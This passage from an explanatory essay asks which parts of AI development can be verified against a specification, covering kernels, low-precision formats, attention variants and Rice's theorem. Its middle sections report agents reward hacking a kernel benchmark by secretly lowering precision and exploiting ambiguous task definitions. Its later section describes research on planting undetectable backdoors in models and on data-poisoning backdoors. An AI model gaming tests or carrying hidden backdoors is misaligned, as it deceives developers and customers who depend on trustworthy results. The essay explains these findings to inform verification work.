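| Circuit | Yes | Usually | Yes, if the timing assumptions hold | Mostly |
| Layout | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly |
| Kernel | Yes | Often | Yes, unless rounding matters | Yes |
| Training code | For some parts | For those parts | Not always | Speed only |
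| Architecture | Only for basics such as size | Yes, for the basics | No | Speed and memory only |
| Data | Only for basics such as format, and sometimes truth | Sometimes | No | No |

Kernels do well on all four. If two kernels return the same output for every input, swapping one for the other can't change what the model computes, whatever surrounds them. Engineers can time a kernel on the chip and calculate how much faster it could run. Lin and colleagues calculated that no kernel for one operation from a small language model could take less than about 0.06 milliseconds on NVIDIA's B200.

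Only some parts of training code can be checked against a specification. Gradient accumulation can, because it should give the same result as one large batch, but there is no independently correct learning rate to check against.

Data also fails the third condition. A clear explanation of photosynthesis may help a model trained on little biology but add nothing to one already trained on a hundred similar explanations. Small-scale trials can predict the effect, but they still involve trying the data.

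### Kernels that change the numbers on purpose

Chips can multiply numbers faster if each number has fewer bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses four bits per number, which leaves only eight sizes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6) and a sign. Each group of 16 numbers shares a scale that stretches or shrinks this range. If the scale is 1, a kernel multiplying 2.4 by 4.9 rounds them to 2 and 4 and returns 8 instead of 11.76.

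This kernel would fail a comparison with precise arithmetic, although it did what its designers wanted. Engineers can check whether it follows the 4-bit recipe by comparing it with a reference that rounds the same way, but only a training run can show whether a model still learns well with such rough numbers. Whether low precision is acceptable also depends on its purpose. Lin and colleagues list secretly lowering the precision as a form of reward hacking, because some agents did 32-bit tasks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time.

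NVIDIA tested its 4-bit recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) reports that the model's loss stayed close to that of an 8-bit version throughout, with a small gap late in training.

Shorter runs can be misleading. Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, compared several 4-bit recipes on models with 8 and 30 billion parameters. The recipes' ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first. When every layer used 4-bit arithmetic, training of the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens, although a similar recipe had worked on small models in shorter runs. With the last 15% of layers in 16-bit arithmetic, the model trained on a trillion tokens and its final loss was less than 1.2% above that of a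 fully 16-bit model. Agrusa and colleagues conclude that short trials are useful for catching severe instability but can't establish whether a recipe will preserve accuracy at scale.

Rounding can also ruin training when a kernel computes exactly the right formula. For more than two years, programmers had reported that GPT-2 models trained with 16-bit FlashAttention could fail suddenly after several thousand steps. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced one such case to a quantity that the kernel uses to calculate gradients. There are two ways to compute it:

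δ = Σ dOᵢ · Oᵢ  or  δ = Σ dPₜ · Pₜ

O is the output of attention, P holds the weights it gives to earlier tokens, and dO and dP describe how changes in O and P would affect the loss. The two sums are equal in exact arithmetic, so a proof using real numbers would show that either is correct. FlashAttention uses the first because it is more efficient. When Qiu and Yao switched to the second, training became stable.

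The first sum failed because the rounding errors in O tended to have the same sign. Ten thousand errors of 0.01 typically add up to about 1 if their signs are random, but to 100 if they all have the same sign. In one addition, −4.70399 became −4.71875, an error of about 0.3%, which a test with a 1% tolerance would accept. Qiu and Yao found the cause by repeating the training with the same data in the same order and changing one part at a time. They studied only GPT-2 models, so other failures may have other causes.

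Parts that are each accurate enough can also produce conflicting results. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in the software that runs Claude, where some operations worked in 16 bits and others in 32. Suppose two candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.3012 and 0.3008. In the 16-bit format both become about 0.3008, a tie, while a 32-bit operation ranks the first one higher. In Claude's case, such conflicts sometimes removed the most likely token from consideration.

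### The specification gap

A component can meet its specification and still be a poor choice. This specification gap is small for most kernels, because once a kernel is correct, it mainly needs to be fast. A carelessly worded specification can also create a gap. Lin and colleagues removed some tasks from their benchmark after finding in testing that agents could exploit ambiguities in the task definitions to get fast times without writing faster kernels.

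A layout can obey every manufacturing rule and match its netlist, but have such long wires that the chip runs slowly. If its slowest signal takes 1.2 nanoseconds, the chip can run at about 830 megahertz. The layout passes if the specification requires 800, even if another arrangement of the same parts could reach 1,000. Engineers can get closer to that speed by requiring a faster chip, or by routing several layouts and comparing them. Routing takes hours per layout, and AlphaChip's proxy cost, which is much faster to compute, was a poor guide to timing. But engineers can find out how good a layout is before a factory makes the chip.

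Proving that every training example is true doesn't ensure that a model will learn the right rule from them. Suppose a developer wants to teach a model to add whole numbers from 0 to 99, and uses a program to prove every sum in the training set. There are 10,000 possible sums, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. In 3,025 of them, neither column adds up to more than 9, so there is nothing to carry. If the training set contains only these, every example is true but also fits a false rule that adds each column and drops any carry. A model that learned this rule would get every training example right and the other 6,975 sums wrong, answering 32 instead of 42 for 17 + 25, for example.

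The developer could add a requirement that the dataset include sums that involve carrying. That works for addition because people know exactly what the model should learn. But nobody can list all the examples a model would need to become good at chemistry, or all the false rules that might be consistent with a set of true statements about chemistry.

### Two kinds of architecture change

Some architecture changes can be proved to leave a network's output unchanged. Suppose a unit in a network computes a number h and adds 4h to the network's output. An AI system replaces the unit with two identical copies that each add 2h. Since 2h + 2h = 4h, the output is the same for every input, and a checker can confirm this without any training.

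The proof applies only to the network's current weights. If a training step would raise the original weight from 4 to 4.1, the same step raises each of the two new weights from 2 to 2.1, for a total of 4.2. The two networks differ after a single step, so someone who plans to continue training has to test which one learns better.

A new attention mechanism is different from the start. Ordinary, or full, attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens so far, while sliding-window attention covers only the latest w tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) gives formulas equivalent to these:

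full: Oₜ = Σ aₛvₛ, for s from 1 to t

window: Oₜ = Σ aₛvₛ, for s from t − w + 1 to t

The v's are the tokens' values, and the a's are weights that add up to 1. With equal weights and values of 1, 2, 3 and 6, full attention returns 3, while a window of the last two tokens returns 4.5. An equivalence checker would report that the functions differ. Engineers could also prove that a kernel computes the window version correctly. Neither result would show whether a model with this mechanism can reason well about a long document.

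The Chinese developer MiniMax had to find that out by training. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, writes in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that small models mixing full and linear attention had matched full attention on standard tests, but at a larger scale the mixture was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. For M2, the team tried sliding-window attention and trained variants on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens before rejecting them all, according to *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026). VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* reports that the score on one long-text test fell from 90 with full attention to 72.

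Another developer got the opposite result. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that combined full attention with windows of only 128 tokens and beat its full-attention baseline on difficult reasoning tests. Without an extra adjustment called an attention sink bias, general test scores fell noticeably. Sun says that sinks were not the reason for MiniMax's failure. MiniMax later chose sparse attention, which looks at only some of the earlier tokens, for its M3 model. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) dates M3 to June 2026.

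These results don't contradict one another, because each applies to a mechanism together with a particular model, dataset and training procedure. Sun warns that an experiment might produce the opposite result after a month of changes to the data.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, from 1951, shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular program.

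Suppose an algorithm could decide whether any given program sorts lists correctly. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then sorts its input. The new program sorts correctly if and only if P stops, so the algorithm could also decide whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

The theorem still allows a proof that a particular program is correct, a checker that sometimes returns "unknown", and a checker that handles only a restricted class of programs. Driscoll and colleagues took the last approach with Volta, which accepts only kernels whose execution path and memory locations don't depend on the data. They proved that, within this class, the equations Volta has to solve for common operations such as softmax are decidable. The restriction still admits many kernels. Driscoll and colleagues cite a study in which 52 of 76 programs from NVIDIA's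 developer kit used the same memory locations for every input.

A finished language model that reads at most 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, has about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, far too many to try. Even with unlimited computing power, a developer would have no specification that gives the right response to most of them. Rice's theorem does not explain why such models are hard to check, because it concerns programs that can use unlimited memory, and these models have a finite number of inputs.

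### Flaws that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that inspecting trained models has limits. It studies backdoors, which are hidden rules that let someone change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. For example, a bank might pay another company to train a model that approves loans, and the company could secretly keep a way to get any application approved.

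"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that a dishonest trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find by testing the classifier on inputs, even with access to the original model for comparison. For two simple kinds of network, a trainer who uses the right data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers can hide the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. The proofs assume, as much of cryptography does, that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program to solve.

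The result concerns flaws planted by a deliberate attacker, so it doesn't imply that ordinary models contain them. Goldwasser and colleagues also didn't prove the stronger version for large networks like Transformers. The result leaves open remedies that don't depend on finding the flaw. A customer could require proof that the trainer ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers from a trusted source, though the proof takes much more computation than the training. Adding random noise to a model's inputs can disrupt some backdoors, but only if the customer knows roughly how much the attacker alters those inputs.

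Flaws that enter through training data may be easier to recover. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered hidden rules that reach a model only through the labels on its training examples (the responses it learns to give). If training can teach the model such a rule, an inspector with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule. A rule that is too hard to learn from examples can't be planted this way. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this.

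The proof assumes the inspector already has representative examples of inputs that trigger the rule, and finding them may be the hardest part. The proof doesn't cover flaws written directly into the weights, and it helps little with subliminal learning, where developers may not know which trait to look for.

### Is it enough to test the finished model?

One could argue that checking a model's parts separately is unnecessary, because developers evaluate every finished model anyway, and if the model does well, its parts must have been good enough.

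A fault that appears only during training may be found after a great deal of computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the 8-billion-parameter run that diverged after 300 billion tokens had used about 1.4 × 10²² operations. A chip doing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need more than five months to perform that many. Checking a kernel with Volta takes minutes at most. A fault in a finished chip takes even longer to correct than a failed training run.

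Small faults are also hard to see in a model's scores. Suppose one version of a model answers 80% of questions correctly and another, with a faulty component, answers 79%. If the versions are tested on separate random sets of questions, each set must contain about 12,800 questions before the gap is twice the usual random error. For a gap of a tenth of a point, each set must contain about 1.28 million. Giving both versions the same questions reduces these numbers, but differences between training runs add noise. Sun writes that the computation needed for a clear result grows "astronomically" as tasks get harder.

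Even an obvious drop in quality doesn't show which component caused it. In August 2025, three separate faults began to degrade Claude's answers. One affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, and Anthropic took about a month to fix it. Another sometimes made an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens return completely wrong results. An older workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, and the symptoms changed depending on whether debugging tools were on. Once engineers had isolated the operation, they could reproduce the fault in a short program that gave the right results on ordinary processors. Anthropic doesn't say whether AI wrote any of the code.

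Anthropic's evaluations had missed the decline that users noticed, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Users can miss problems too. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay on how easily people can verify things, argues that most everyday products have flaws that buyers would pay to remove but don't know to look for. A backdoor is the extreme case, because a model can behave normally on every test question and still contain one.

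The objection is correct for architectures and most data, because developers want these to produce a better model and must train one to find out whether they do. Evaluating the whole system can also catch problems that checks of single parts would miss, such as rounding errors that matter only after thousands of training steps. Some departures from a specification are harmless, so a strict check may reject a component that would have worked.

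Trying a component before fully checking it is also sensible when a fault would appear quickly and be easy to undo. An engineer who needs a kernel for a one-hour experiment can reasonably run a quick reference test and start the experiment, because the worst likely result is a wasted hour.
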